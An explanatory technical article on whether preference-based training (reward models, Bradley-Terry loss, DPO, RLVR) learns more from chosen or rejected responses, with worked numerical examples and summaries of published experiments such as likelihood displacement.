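# Asymmetric learning from preferred and rejected responses in preference-based training

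## What it means to learn more from one response than from the other

Preference-based training methods use comparisons to change how a language model responds. Developers take two responses to the same request, record which one a judge preferred, and train the model on the result. The judge may be a person, another model or a short program. This training happens late in a model's development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. The model has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect responses they consider good and train the model to make them more likely. Unlike SFT, preference-based training also uses rejected responses, which raises the question of whether the model learns more from the preferred response or the rejected one.

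Researchers disagree about whether models learn more from the preferred or the rejected response, sometimes even when they study the same method. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, concluded that direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, lowers the probability of the rejected response faster than it raises that of the preferred one. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reported greater sensitivity to the preferred response. Psychologists have a similar dispute about people, who seem to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Much of the disagreement about language models depends on what "more" refers to.

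### A prompt, two poems and a label

Suppose a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. Another opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks the rule with its first word. A judge prefers the first poem. The prompt, the two poems and the judge's preference make up a preference pair, in which the first poem is the chosen response and the second is the rejected response. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert built this example by prompting a model twice, once with the rule and once without it.

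A preference label gives limited information. It doesn't show what is wrong with the rejected response or establish that the chosen one is good. Lambert stresses that a chosen response is often just the better of those available. A model can still learn from the comparison when both responses are right or both are wrong.

### What the training does with the feedback

A reward model turns such comparisons into scores. It is a language model with a small extra output that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. During training it scores both poems, and each update raises the chosen poem's score relative to the other's. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*. Training can therefore widen the gap by raising the chosen poem's score, lowering the other's, or both. Developers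 then use the reward model to score new responses from the model they want to improve, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses.

DPO drops the separate grader and works directly with the probabilities the language model already assigns to the two poems. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, called the reference model, and compares each poem's current probability with its probability under that copy. Training raises the chosen poem's probability relative to the rejected poem's. The objective can therefore improve even when the chosen poem loses probability, as long as the rejected poem loses proportionally more.

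Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not need pairs of responses. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an arithmetic problem: Alice has three apples, buys two more and gives one away, so how many does she have now? The policy writes several answers, and a program checks each one, giving +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Because each answer is scored separately, a researcher can train on only the correct answers or only the incorrect ones, as Zhu and colleagues did. A preference pair cannot be split this way, because removing either response leaves nothing to compare the other with.

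### Chosen, correct, and better than expected

A chosen response is one that was preferred to another response, whereas a correct response is one that meets a standard, so a chosen response can be incorrect. For example, the policy might answer the apple question once with 5 and once with 40, both wrong, and a judge might prefer 5 because it is closer to the right answer. In mathematics, developers can make the two distinctions coincide by building each pair from one correct and one incorrect answer. Some feedback doesn't involve pairs at all. Users who click the thumbs-up button in a chat window are rating a single response, and outcome reward models learn from single responses labeled correct or incorrect.

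Whether an outcome is better or worse than expected depends on the learner's expectations. A pass mark is good news to a student who expected to fail, but not news to one who was sure of passing. The prediction error is the outcome received minus the outcome expected, and experiments on how people learn from good and bad outcomes often use this contrast. The advantage in reinforcement learning is similar. It measures how much better a response scored than the policy's responses to that problem usually do. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) defines positive and negative samples by whether the advantage is above or below zero. It adds that the positive samples are the correct answers under GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. The sign of the advantage therefore matches correctness, but its size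 can differ between correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score −1, and nine attempts in ten are correct, the average reward is 0.8, so a correct answer is 0.2 above the average and the wrong answer is 1.8 below it.

DPO also involves an expectation, since the policy's probabilities imply how often a response should win its comparisons. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analysed a simplified setting in which responses absent from the data keep their probability. In that setting, a DPO step raises a response's probability if it wins more often than expected and lowers it if it wins less often. A response that wins six comparisons in ten therefore loses probability if it was expected to win eight, even though it is usually chosen.

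### Five measures of "more"

The easiest measure to compute is the size of the gradient. Training lowers a number, called the loss, in small steps, and the gradient describes how steeply the loss changes as some other quantity changes. One can compare the gradients on the chosen and rejected responses by hand, without training anything, but the result depends on which quantity one picks.

A more tangible measure is how much a response's probability has changed since training began. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to train a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and variants of "Yes" were among the replies that became more probable. Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for cases like this, where the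 chosen response becomes less probable while the preference loss decreases.

Those two measures can give different results for the same pair. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) consider a policy partway through DPO training that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected response 0.02. The first two rows below follow their analysis. The last row adds a simple step that changes each probability by 10 percent of its value, in opposite directions.

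| Quantity | Chosen (0.10) | Rejected (0.02) | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gradient, by logarithm of the probability | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Relative gradient, by the probability itself | 10 | 50 | rejected, five times |
| Change in probability after the step | +0.010 | −0.002 | chosen, five times |

The gradient with respect to probability is larger for the rejected response because a change of 0.001 is a much bigger proportional change to 0.02 than to 0.10. The step in the last row moves the chosen response further for the same reason, since 10 percent of a larger number is more. Real updates are more complicated because both responses depend on the same network weights, so moving one probability also moves the other with it, as happened with "No". Still, the arithmetic shows why the conclusions in the dispute over DPO need not contradict each other. Feng and colleagues compared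 gradients with respect to the ratio of each probability to the reference model's, while *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* considered how an update affects the probabilities of the two responses.

Neither measure shows how well the trained model performs, so researchers also improve one side of the data, hold the other fixed, and test the final model. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses consistently raised performance, while changes in the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. This result bears on which responses to spend effort improving, and it can hold even when the rejected responses contribute the larger gradient.

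Final performance also depends on how many attempts the test allows per problem. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its correct answers only, it solved more problems on a single attempt. With more than eight attempts per problem, however, the share it solved at least once fell below that of the model before this training, because its answers had become less varied.

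Another option is to measure the gain per added example. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. For each test question, they picked the option that the first copy rated most likely relative to the second. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers raised accuracy by nearly 15 percent, while doubling the number of right answers in a model trained only on right answers added less than 1 percent on average. The jump occurs only between about 64 and 256 examples, and the combined system can only choose among the options given. Hamdan and Yuret doubt that a few wrong answers could convey much new information, and think the wrong answers brought out knowledge the model already had. One of their controls fits that reading, since even "wrong answers" taken from an unrelated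 test raised accuracy to 70 percent, compared with 66 percent for the model trained only on right answers.

Psychologists usually cannot inspect a learner's internal workings, so they estimate learning rates from behaviour. A participant chooses repeatedly between options and sees the outcome of each choice. The researcher assumes that each outcome shifts the participant's expectation by a fraction of the prediction error, with one fraction for outcomes better than expected and another for outcomes worse than expected, then finds the two values that best reproduce the choices. If the fraction for better-than-expected outcomes is higher, the participant has, by this measure, learned more from them. The same procedure can be applied to non-human learners, provided the assumed model resembles what the learner is actually doing.

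### The learner or the feedback

A difference on one of these measures might reflect an asymmetry of the learner, in which case it remains when both kinds of feedback carry equal information. Or it might reflect an asymmetry of the feedback, which arises because one kind carries more information, or more reliable information. Even a learner that treats both kinds the same way would show this second sort of difference.

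On a question with four options, learning that an answer is right identifies the correct option, while learning that it is wrong leaves three possibilities, so a success gives more information. A failure can also be more informative than a success. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, study quick checks, such as a handful of tests for a computer program. A failed test is reliable evidence of a fault, but a program that passes may contain a fault the tests missed. They therefore treat the passes as unlabeled and update the policy only by making the failures less likely.

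To tell the explanations apart, researchers can make success and failure feedback equally informative and check whether a difference in learning remains. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, tested people on questions with only two possible answers, so being told "wrong" also revealed the right answer, and still found less learning after failure. Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, pointed out that the scoring favoured success, because a participant who learned nothing and answered consistently was scored as correct after success and incorrect after failure. Scores of 85 percent after success and 65 percent after failure could therefore come from unequal learning or, just as easily, from equal learning plus a habit of answering consistently.

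Both explanations can also hold at once. *Feedback Valence Affects Auditory Perceptual Learning Independently of Feedback Probability* varied whether feedback was positive or negative separately from what it implied about performance on a listening task. Positive feedback led to more learning than negative feedback, though the difference was only just significant. Feedback that implied the listener was doing badly also led to more learning than feedback that implied the listener was doing well.

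What counts as equal information is somewhat debatable. The review *You Think Failure Is Hard?* holds that the information in failure is harder to extract because it is less direct. Even with two options, the learner must take an extra step from "not this one" to "the other one". The definitions above attribute a difference caused by that step to the learner, because the information was available. Someone who counted only readily usable information would attribute the difference to the feedback.

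The two responses in a preference pair share one label but provide different information. If the responses are poems, the chosen one is an example of what to write, while the rejected one rules out a single text among countless bad ones. If the two poems differ by only one word, though, the rejected one identifies the fault quite precisely. What the policy can already do probably matters as well. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only incorrect answers and found them about equally effective where the model was already strong in the domain. Where it was weak, training on correct answers was more reliable, presumably because suppressing a wrong answer helps little when the model has no better one to give instead.

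## How a reward model uses the two responses

The standard loss for training a reward model depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, so it can't favour either response. If a trained reward model has learned more from one response than the other, the cause must be in how the network represents the responses or in the data.

### Equal and opposite pushes

The standard loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Call the score of the chosen response *c* and the score of the rejected response *r*. The model's predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is

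P = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − r))

and the Bradley-Terry loss is −log P. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it by asking which scores make the recorded preferences most probable. Differentiating the loss by each score gives

- by the chosen score: −(1 − P)
- by the rejected score: +(1 − P)

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with a strength of 1 − P. The worse the model predicted the label, the stronger the push. If the chosen response leads by 0.5, P is about 0.62 and each push is about 0.38. If it leads by 3, each push is about 0.05, and if it trails by 3, each is about 0.95. Measured by the gradient with respect to the scores, a reward model therefore always learns equally from the chosen and rejected responses.

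### How the scores can still move unequally

The reward model first turns a response into a list of numbers, called its representation or features. A final layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Training changes the score only indirectly, by adjusting these weights and the layers beneath them.

Suppose this final layer, the scoring head, has two weights, both starting at zero. The chosen response has features (3, 0) and the rejected response has features (0, 1). Both scores are 0, so P is 0.5 and each push is 0.5. The weights change by the step size times the push times the chosen features minus the rejected features. With a step size of 0.1, that is 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, −1), so the new weights are 0.15 and −0.05. The chosen response now scores 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 and the rejected response scores −0.05.

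The chosen response's score moved nine times as far as the rejected response's, although the loss weights both equally. The chosen response's feature is three times as large, which triples the weight update and then triples the effect of that update on the score. The asymmetry depends on feature size, whichever response was preferred, so if the labels were swapped, the score of the response with the large feature would fall by 0.45 and the other would rise by 0.05.

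When the two responses share features, a score can even move in the opposite direction from its push. If the rejected response had features (2, 1), the same step would produce weights of 0.05 and −0.05. The chosen score would rise to 0.15, but the rejected score would also rise, to 0.05.

Adding a constant to every score leaves a reward model's predictions unchanged. How far a score moved is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. In the first example, subtracting 0.2 from both scores would turn +0.45 and −0.05 into +0.25 and −0.25, which hides the unevenness. Comparing both responses with a third one reveals it again. A response with features (0, 0) keeps its score of 0, so it now trails the chosen response by 0.45 and leads the rejected one by only 0.05. Adding a constant to all three scores doesn't change those gaps.

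### The distance between the two responses

The difference between the features also determines how much a pair changes the model overall. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) splits the size of the gradient into the push, 1 − P, and the distance between the two representations. For the scoring head, the size of the gradient is exactly the push times the distance. For the rest of the network, the distance gives only an upper limit, which relies on an assumption about how smoothly the representations change. In the examples above, the pair with features (3, 0) and (0, 1) has a distance of about 3.2, against 1.4 for the overlapping pair, so the same push produces more than twice the gradient at the head.

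To check this in real models, Xie and colleagues grouped preference pairs by score difference, which holds the push nearly constant, and found that the gradient still grew with distance. In RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs for testing reward models, reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest average gradients. Many of them contain two nearly identical programs, one of which has a bug. In one pair, the task is to find the largest prime factor of a number *n*, and the faulty program checks whether *n* is prime instead of checking the candidate factor *j*. By contrast, a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request are far apart and produce a large update.

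Under the standard loss, then, the rejected responses that show a fault most precisely tend to produce the weakest updates. Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two responses and multiplies the result by a running average of the distances in recent batches. They trained reward models from two small language models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, on two datasets of 80,000 pairs. They then measured the share of RewardBench pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

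| Starting model and training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average of all categories, standard loss | Average of all categories, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

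A repeat with five random seeds and half the Unified-Feedback data gave a similar gain in reasoning, 5.2 points with a margin of about 2. Outside reasoning the gains were small, and the Llama model trained on Skywork data got slightly worse at chat and safety. The correction also depends heavily on the running average. Without it, the Gemma model's reasoning accuracy fell to 65 percent, well below its accuracy with the standard loss. NormBT also helped when Xie and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of up to about 400 responses, but they didn't train a policy against the reward models.

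The distance between two responses is the same whichever one the judge preferred, so Xie and colleagues' result is about how much a reward model learns from the pair as a whole. It gives no reason to expect the model to learn more from either the chosen or the rejected response.

### Which gaps teach best, and how often the label is wrong

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, seem to recommend the opposite of NormBT. They trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, used it to score every pair, and kept only the pairs with the largest score gaps. They trained a new reward model on these pairs, then trained a policy against it. They mainly measured the policy's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's chosen responses. With a 7-billion-parameter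 Llama 2 model, the win rate was 80 percent using all the data and 90 percent using the 60 percent of pairs with the widest gaps. A Mistral model of the same size went from 64 to 75 percent, and a 3-billion-parameter model from 65 to 70. These filtered results are the best over several cut-offs, but random subsets, given the same choice of sizes, did worse in all three cases. Keeping much less than half of the data generally hurt, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the remaining preferences being too simple.

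They attribute this to label noise. If six judges in ten would prefer one response, a label from a single judge will be for the other response four times in ten, and either way it won't show that judges were split. Pairs with wide gaps are mostly ones on which judges agree. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each, its verdicts on the fifth with the widest gaps were unanimous for more than half of the pairs and matched the original label 83 percent of the time. Its verdicts on the fifth with the narrowest gaps were much less consistent. Reward models trained only on the narrow-gap pairs ranked fewer than half of the test pairs correctly.

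Wrong labels are harmful under the Bradley-Terry loss because they produce large updates when the model already ranks the responses correctly. Suppose the model scores the better response 3 points higher. With the correct label, the gradient on each score has a magnitude of about 0.05. With the labels reversed, the magnitude is about 0.95, roughly twenty times as large, and the update moves both scores in the wrong direction. This kind of noise can't affect only the chosen response, because a reversed label is wrong about both.

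Lin and colleagues measure the gap between two responses' scores, while Xie and colleagues measure the distance between their representations. Two responses with nearly the same features must get nearly the same score, so NormBT gives extra weight to many pairs that Lin and colleagues would discard. Both approaches probably helped because their data differed. Xie and colleagues used curated datasets from which pairs with identical ratings had been removed, so a close pair was usually a hard case with a reliable label. They acknowledge that near-duplicates of similar quality would need different handling. In HH-RLHF, a narrow gap more often meant that the judges had no clear preference. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study varied the noise while holding the distance fixed.

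Careful curation doesn't guarantee sound labels either. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rescored several popular preference datasets with an independent reward model and found that the model's scores often disagreed with the GPT-4 ratings in one of them, UltraFeedback, though the reward model could be wrong in those cases.

### When one side looks alike

An asymmetry between chosen and rejected responses can build up over many pairs even if their features are equally large. Suppose that in ten pairs, every chosen response has the same single feature, while each rejected response has a different one, and all the features have size 1. The weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, as before. One step on the sum of the ten losses raises the weight on the shared feature by 0.5, because all ten pairs add to it, and lowers each of the ten other weights by 0.05. The chosen scores therefore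 move ten times as far as the rejected ones. If the rejected responses shared a feature and the chosen ones each had a different one, the rejected scores would move ten times as far instead.

Real data has this kind of uniformity on both sides. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the chosen responses put the final answer in a box and the rejected ones put it after the words "# Answer". A reward model that favors boxed answers could rank those pairs correctly without assessing the mathematics. *HelpSteer3-Preference* contrasts this with a harder benchmark, where one strong model writes the chosen responses and the rejected ones are copies with errors inserted, sometimes by changing a single word. The best reward model ranked only 56 percent of that benchmark's hard subset correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

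*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives suggestive evidence about what reward models learn from rejected responses. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies (a token is a word or a fragment of one) as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some models scored words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected training examples, so the models learned to give the words themselves low scores. They didn't trace the scores back to the training data, though.

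### Scoring each response on its own

When a reward model learns from single solutions, as outcome reward models do, the upward and downward pushes can differ in size. In the simplest version, the model converts a solution's score into a probability that the solution is correct. The upward push on a correct solution is 1 minus that probability, and the downward push on an incorrect solution is the probability itself. If a correct solution scores 2 and an incorrect one scores 1, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73, so the upward push is 0.12 and the downward push is 0.73, about six times as large. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the same scores would make both pushes 0.27.

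The imbalance arises because the model gives both solutions high scores. If it gave both low scores, the correct one would produce the larger update. The mix of labels also matters, because there may not be equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, as there are when every pair contributes one of each.

Outcome reward models usually make a prediction at every token, and Lambert notes that training gives every token the solution's final label. A solution with nine sound steps and one mistake is therefore labeled incorrect throughout. The feedback is asymmetric because negative labels are less accurate than positive ones about individual steps.

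Ratings of single responses and direct comparisons can also carry different information. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) started with a reward model that was trained to predict human ratings of single responses and scored 93.0 on RewardBench. Converting the same ratings into pairs and continuing training with a Bradley-Terry loss left the score at 92.9. Continuing with new preference judgments raised it to 93.7. The differences are small and the scores are already near the benchmark's maximum, but the results suggest that the new judgments helped and that the change of loss alone didn't.

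### The missing one-sided experiment

The most direct test would train several reward models with the same chosen responses, varying only the quality of the rejected ones, and then do the reverse. Pan and colleagues ran such a comparison for DPO, but there appears to be no published equivalent for reward models.

The closest experiments alter both responses together. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the chosen and rejected responses down to their opening portions before training a reward model, then measured its accuracy on RewardBench. With the Skywork data, keeping the first 40 percent of each response gave 76.4 percent accuracy, slightly above the 75.9 percent from full responses, while keeping 25 percent gave 69.9 percent. Much of what the model uses evidently comes early in the responses. Because both responses were cut alike, the experiment doesn't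 show whether the model relied on the opening of the chosen response or that of the rejected one.

An experiment that replaces only one response also changes the quality gap between the two. If worse rejected responses produced a better reward model, the cause might be more reliable labels, as Lin and colleagues would predict. An experiment could avoid this problem by keeping the gap fixed and raising or lowering the quality of both responses together. For example, on a five-point quality scale, one reward model could train on pairs rated 5 and 3 and another on pairs rated 3 and 1.

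### Telling good from excellent, and bad from good

Researchers have also looked for asymmetry in finished reward models by testing whether they make finer or more accurate distinctions at one end of the quality range. In Christian and colleagues' vocabulary test, all ten models gave most tokens low scores and spread a few good ones over a long upper tail. In eight of the ten, scores rose more steeply with a word's positivity among positive words than among negative words. When the question asked for the *worst* thing ever, the average pattern reversed and scores became more sensitive to differences among negative words, though only five models showed this. This suggests that the models are more sensitive to differences among words that suit the question, rather than having a general preference for positive words.

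Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with a human ranking from a public website where people choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The rankings agreed only weakly at both ends, but agreed more on the 100 items that people ranked highest (rank correlation 0.19) than on the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). Some items had only a few comparisons, so part of the disagreement may be noise in the human ranking.

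Spreading out the scores of good responses is only useful if the responses differ in quality. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a question with several equally correct answers, which asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year, got −18.8. Viswanathan and colleagues show mathematically that a reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still give different scores to equally good ones. A policy trained on those scores can learn to favor responses for reasons unrelated to quality.

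Errors among the highest scores also matter when developers sample many answers and keep the one that scores highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that correct answers scored higher on average, but that the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. Suppose both sets of scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. About 2 percent of the correct answers score above 3, but nearly 7 percent of the incorrect ones do. This reward model would usually score the correct answer higher in an ordinary pair, but would still often pick a wrong answer from a large sample.

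In robotics, reward models have trouble scoring bad behaviour. *Position* (2026) tested reward models that judge videos of robots at work. On simple tasks such as picking up and placing objects, they ranked 72 to 77 percent of pairs the same way people did, but their accuracy approached chance as tasks became more complex. On videos of failures, their scores kept rising while the robot was failing. *Position* argues that the models had learned to reward visible progress because it went along with success in their training data, and that they need more examples of bad behaviour.

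A reward model's accuracy among the best responses probably matters most for the language model's policy. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the standard result that reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty strength is 0.2, the factor for a response scoring 0.9 is about 55 times the factor for one scoring 0.1, so scoring errors among the best responses do far more damage. In the paper's calculations, a reward that ranked only the top tenth of responses correctly came close to the best achievable win rate once the policy had moved a moderate distance from the reference model.

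They tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model checks, rather than with Bradley-Terry reward models. A policy trained on the initial rubrics won 31.3 percent of comparisons against a stronger model on general prompts. Refining each rubric by contrasting two good responses raised this to 33.5 percent, and contrasting two great responses raised it to 36.8 percent. The weaker response in a great pair is still very good, so a response doesn't have to be bad to be useful as a contrast. But both responses in a great pair are better than those in a good pair, and the experiment doesn't separate their contributions.

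## How direct preference optimization moves the two probabilities

DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to a policy's probabilities. Unlike a reward model's scores, these must add up to one over all possible responses. If the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses rises or falls, the total probability of all other responses, including many that no judge saw, must change by the same amount in the opposite direction.

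### The loss and its gradient

DPO scores each response by how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Writing π for the policy's probability and π_ref for the reference model's, the score of a response *y* is

score(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The score is zero if the response's probability hasn't changed and negative if it has fallen. Developers choose the constant β, commonly 0.1. DPO then puts the two scores into the Bradley-Terry loss:

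loss = −log σ(score(chosen) − score(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Differentiating by the model's weights gives

gradient = −β × w × (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected))

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights and w = σ(score(rejected) − score(chosen)). This w is the same push, 1 − P, that a reward model applies to its two scores. The factor βw multiplies both terms, so by the gradient with respect to log-probability, DPO pushes equally hard on the chosen and the rejected response.

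The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so all scores start at zero and w starts at 0.5. It then falls slowly. With β at 0.1, w drops to 0.05 only after the ratio between the two probabilities has grown by a factor of about six trillion. Small changes per token can multiply to a factor this large, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both responses are 300 tokens long, it is enough for token probabilities to rise by an average of 5 percent in the preferred response and fall by an average of 5 percent in the rejected one.

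### One step on three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The policy gives the chosen one a probability of 0.4, the rejected one 0.1, and a third, which isn't in the pair, 0.5. It computes these from three numbers called logits, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. Assume for now that training can change each logit separately. DPO then raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected one by the same amount, and leaves the third unchanged.

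A step of 0.5 multiplies the chosen response's share by 1.65 and the rejected response's share by 0.61. The shares now add up to 1.22, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities.

| Response | Before | After | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.14 | +0.30 |
| Rejected | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.70 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.20 |

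Dividing by 1.22 subtracts 0.20 from every log-probability, so the equal pushes of 0.5 become +0.30 for the chosen response and −0.70 for the rejected one. The rejected response moved further in log-probability, although the chosen one moved further in probability. Nearly two thirds of the chosen response's gain in probability came from the third response, on which the judge had given no opinion.

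### Two opposed claims about which side dominates

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the rejected response dominates DPO. They differentiate the loss by each response's own probability, which gives βw divided by that probability. For the three responses above, this is 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125 for the chosen response and 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 for the rejected one. The value for the rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

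*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* derives that the chosen response's probability moves farther than the rejected response's by a factor equal to the ratio of the two probabilities, which is four here. The derivation assumes that the gradients of the two log-probabilities are about the same size and nearly perpendicular, so that raising one response's probability barely affects the other's. In the three-response step, the actual factor is 2.8 because the responses' probabilities have a fixed total and the assumptions hold only roughly.

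As with the earlier pair at 0.10 and 0.02, the two claims concern different quantities and can both be right. Swapping the labels tests whether either claim depends on which response is chosen. The chosen response then starts at 0.1 and the rejected one at 0.4, and the same step takes them to 0.18 and 0.27.

| Measure | Larger side with chosen 0.4, rejected 0.1 | Larger side with chosen 0.1, rejected 0.4 |
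|---|---|---|
| Gradient by logit | equal | equal |
| Gradient by probability | rejected, 4 times | chosen, 4 times |
| Change in log-probability | rejected, 2.3 times | chosen, 1.5 times |
| Change in probability | chosen, 2.8 times | rejected, 1.6 times |

Both claims depend on the chosen response being more probable than the rejected one. If it is less probable, every inequality reverses, so these measures reflect which response was more probable, regardless of which one the judge preferred. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* says the chosen response generally becomes the more probable one as training goes on, which makes sense because the loss rewards raising the ratio of its probability to the rejected response's.

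Cho and colleagues make another argument, which does depend on the label. A probability can't exceed one, but it can be halved indefinitely. In the example, the chosen response's probability can grow at most 2.5-fold, which adds 0.09 to the gap between the scores when β is 0.1. Cutting the rejected response's probability to a hundredth of its starting value adds 0.46, and training can keep lowering it. The loss can therefore approach zero through changes to the rejected response alone. This asymmetry probably matters less in practice for long responses, because a chosen response of several hundred tokens may start with a probability of e^−200, which leaves it a lot of room to rise.

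In training runs, the log-probability of rejected responses tends to move further than that of chosen responses. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen 0.5B on 1 percent of the UltraFeedback preference dataset for 100 passes, an extreme setting they chose to make the dynamics visible. Both log-probabilities fell, and the rejected one fell more sharply. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a rejected score of −14.2 in a run where the chosen score stayed within 0.1 of zero, so almost all of the gap came from making rejected responses less likely. However, that method also includes SFT, which may have helped keep the chosen responses' probability stable.

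### How the chosen response can lose probability

If training can change each response's logit separately, a step on a pair can't make the chosen response less likely. The step multiplies the chosen response's exponentiated logit by 1.65, and the sum over all responses always grows by a smaller factor, so the chosen response's probability rises. Likelihood displacement therefore depends on responses sharing parameters, so that an update on one pair also changes the logits of other responses.

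A model with one adjustable number, *h*, can show the effect. Suppose the chosen reply, "No", has probability 0.4, the rejected reply, "Never", has probability 0.1, and a third reply, "Yes", has probability 0.5. Each reply's logit is a fixed part plus a multiple of *h*, which represents how negative the model is. The multiple is 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Raising *h* raises the logit of "No", but it raises the logit of "Never" twice as much. Training can therefore raise "No" relative to "Never" only by lowering *h*, which also makes "No" less likely.

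Lowering *h* by 0.5 reduces the logit of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. The new probabilities are 0.22 for "No", 0.03 for "Never" and 0.75 for "Yes". "No" was four times as likely as "Never" and is now 6.6 times as likely, so the loss is lower, but the model has learned to answer "Yes", the opposite of the preferred response.

If the labels are swapped, the update raises *h* instead, and both replies become more likely. The probability of "Never" rises from 0.10 to 0.22, and that of "No", now the rejected reply, rises from 0.40 to 0.53. Shared parameters can lower or raise both probabilities, depending on how the model represents the two responses.

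Razin and colleagues derived a version of this for real language models, whose final layer holds a vector for every token. When each response is a single token, the chosen token loses more log-probability the more its vector aligns with the rejected token's. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors align with the chosen vector minus the rejected one. If both tokens mean roughly "no", the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and what remains may have little to do with "no".

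### Single tokens and refusals

To test this, Razin and colleagues ran the "No" over "Never" experiment with other models and other one-token replies. They first trained each model on the preferred tokens with SFT, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The figures below are again averages over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token, start and lowest point | Gained probability with a different meaning |
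|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96, 0.27 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.77 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.03 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65, 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The size of the fall in the preferred response's probability is a poor guide to the harm. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" removed nearly all the probability of "Yes", but that probability moved to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to responses substantially worse than the preferred one, as it did when the preferred and rejected tokens were near-synonyms.

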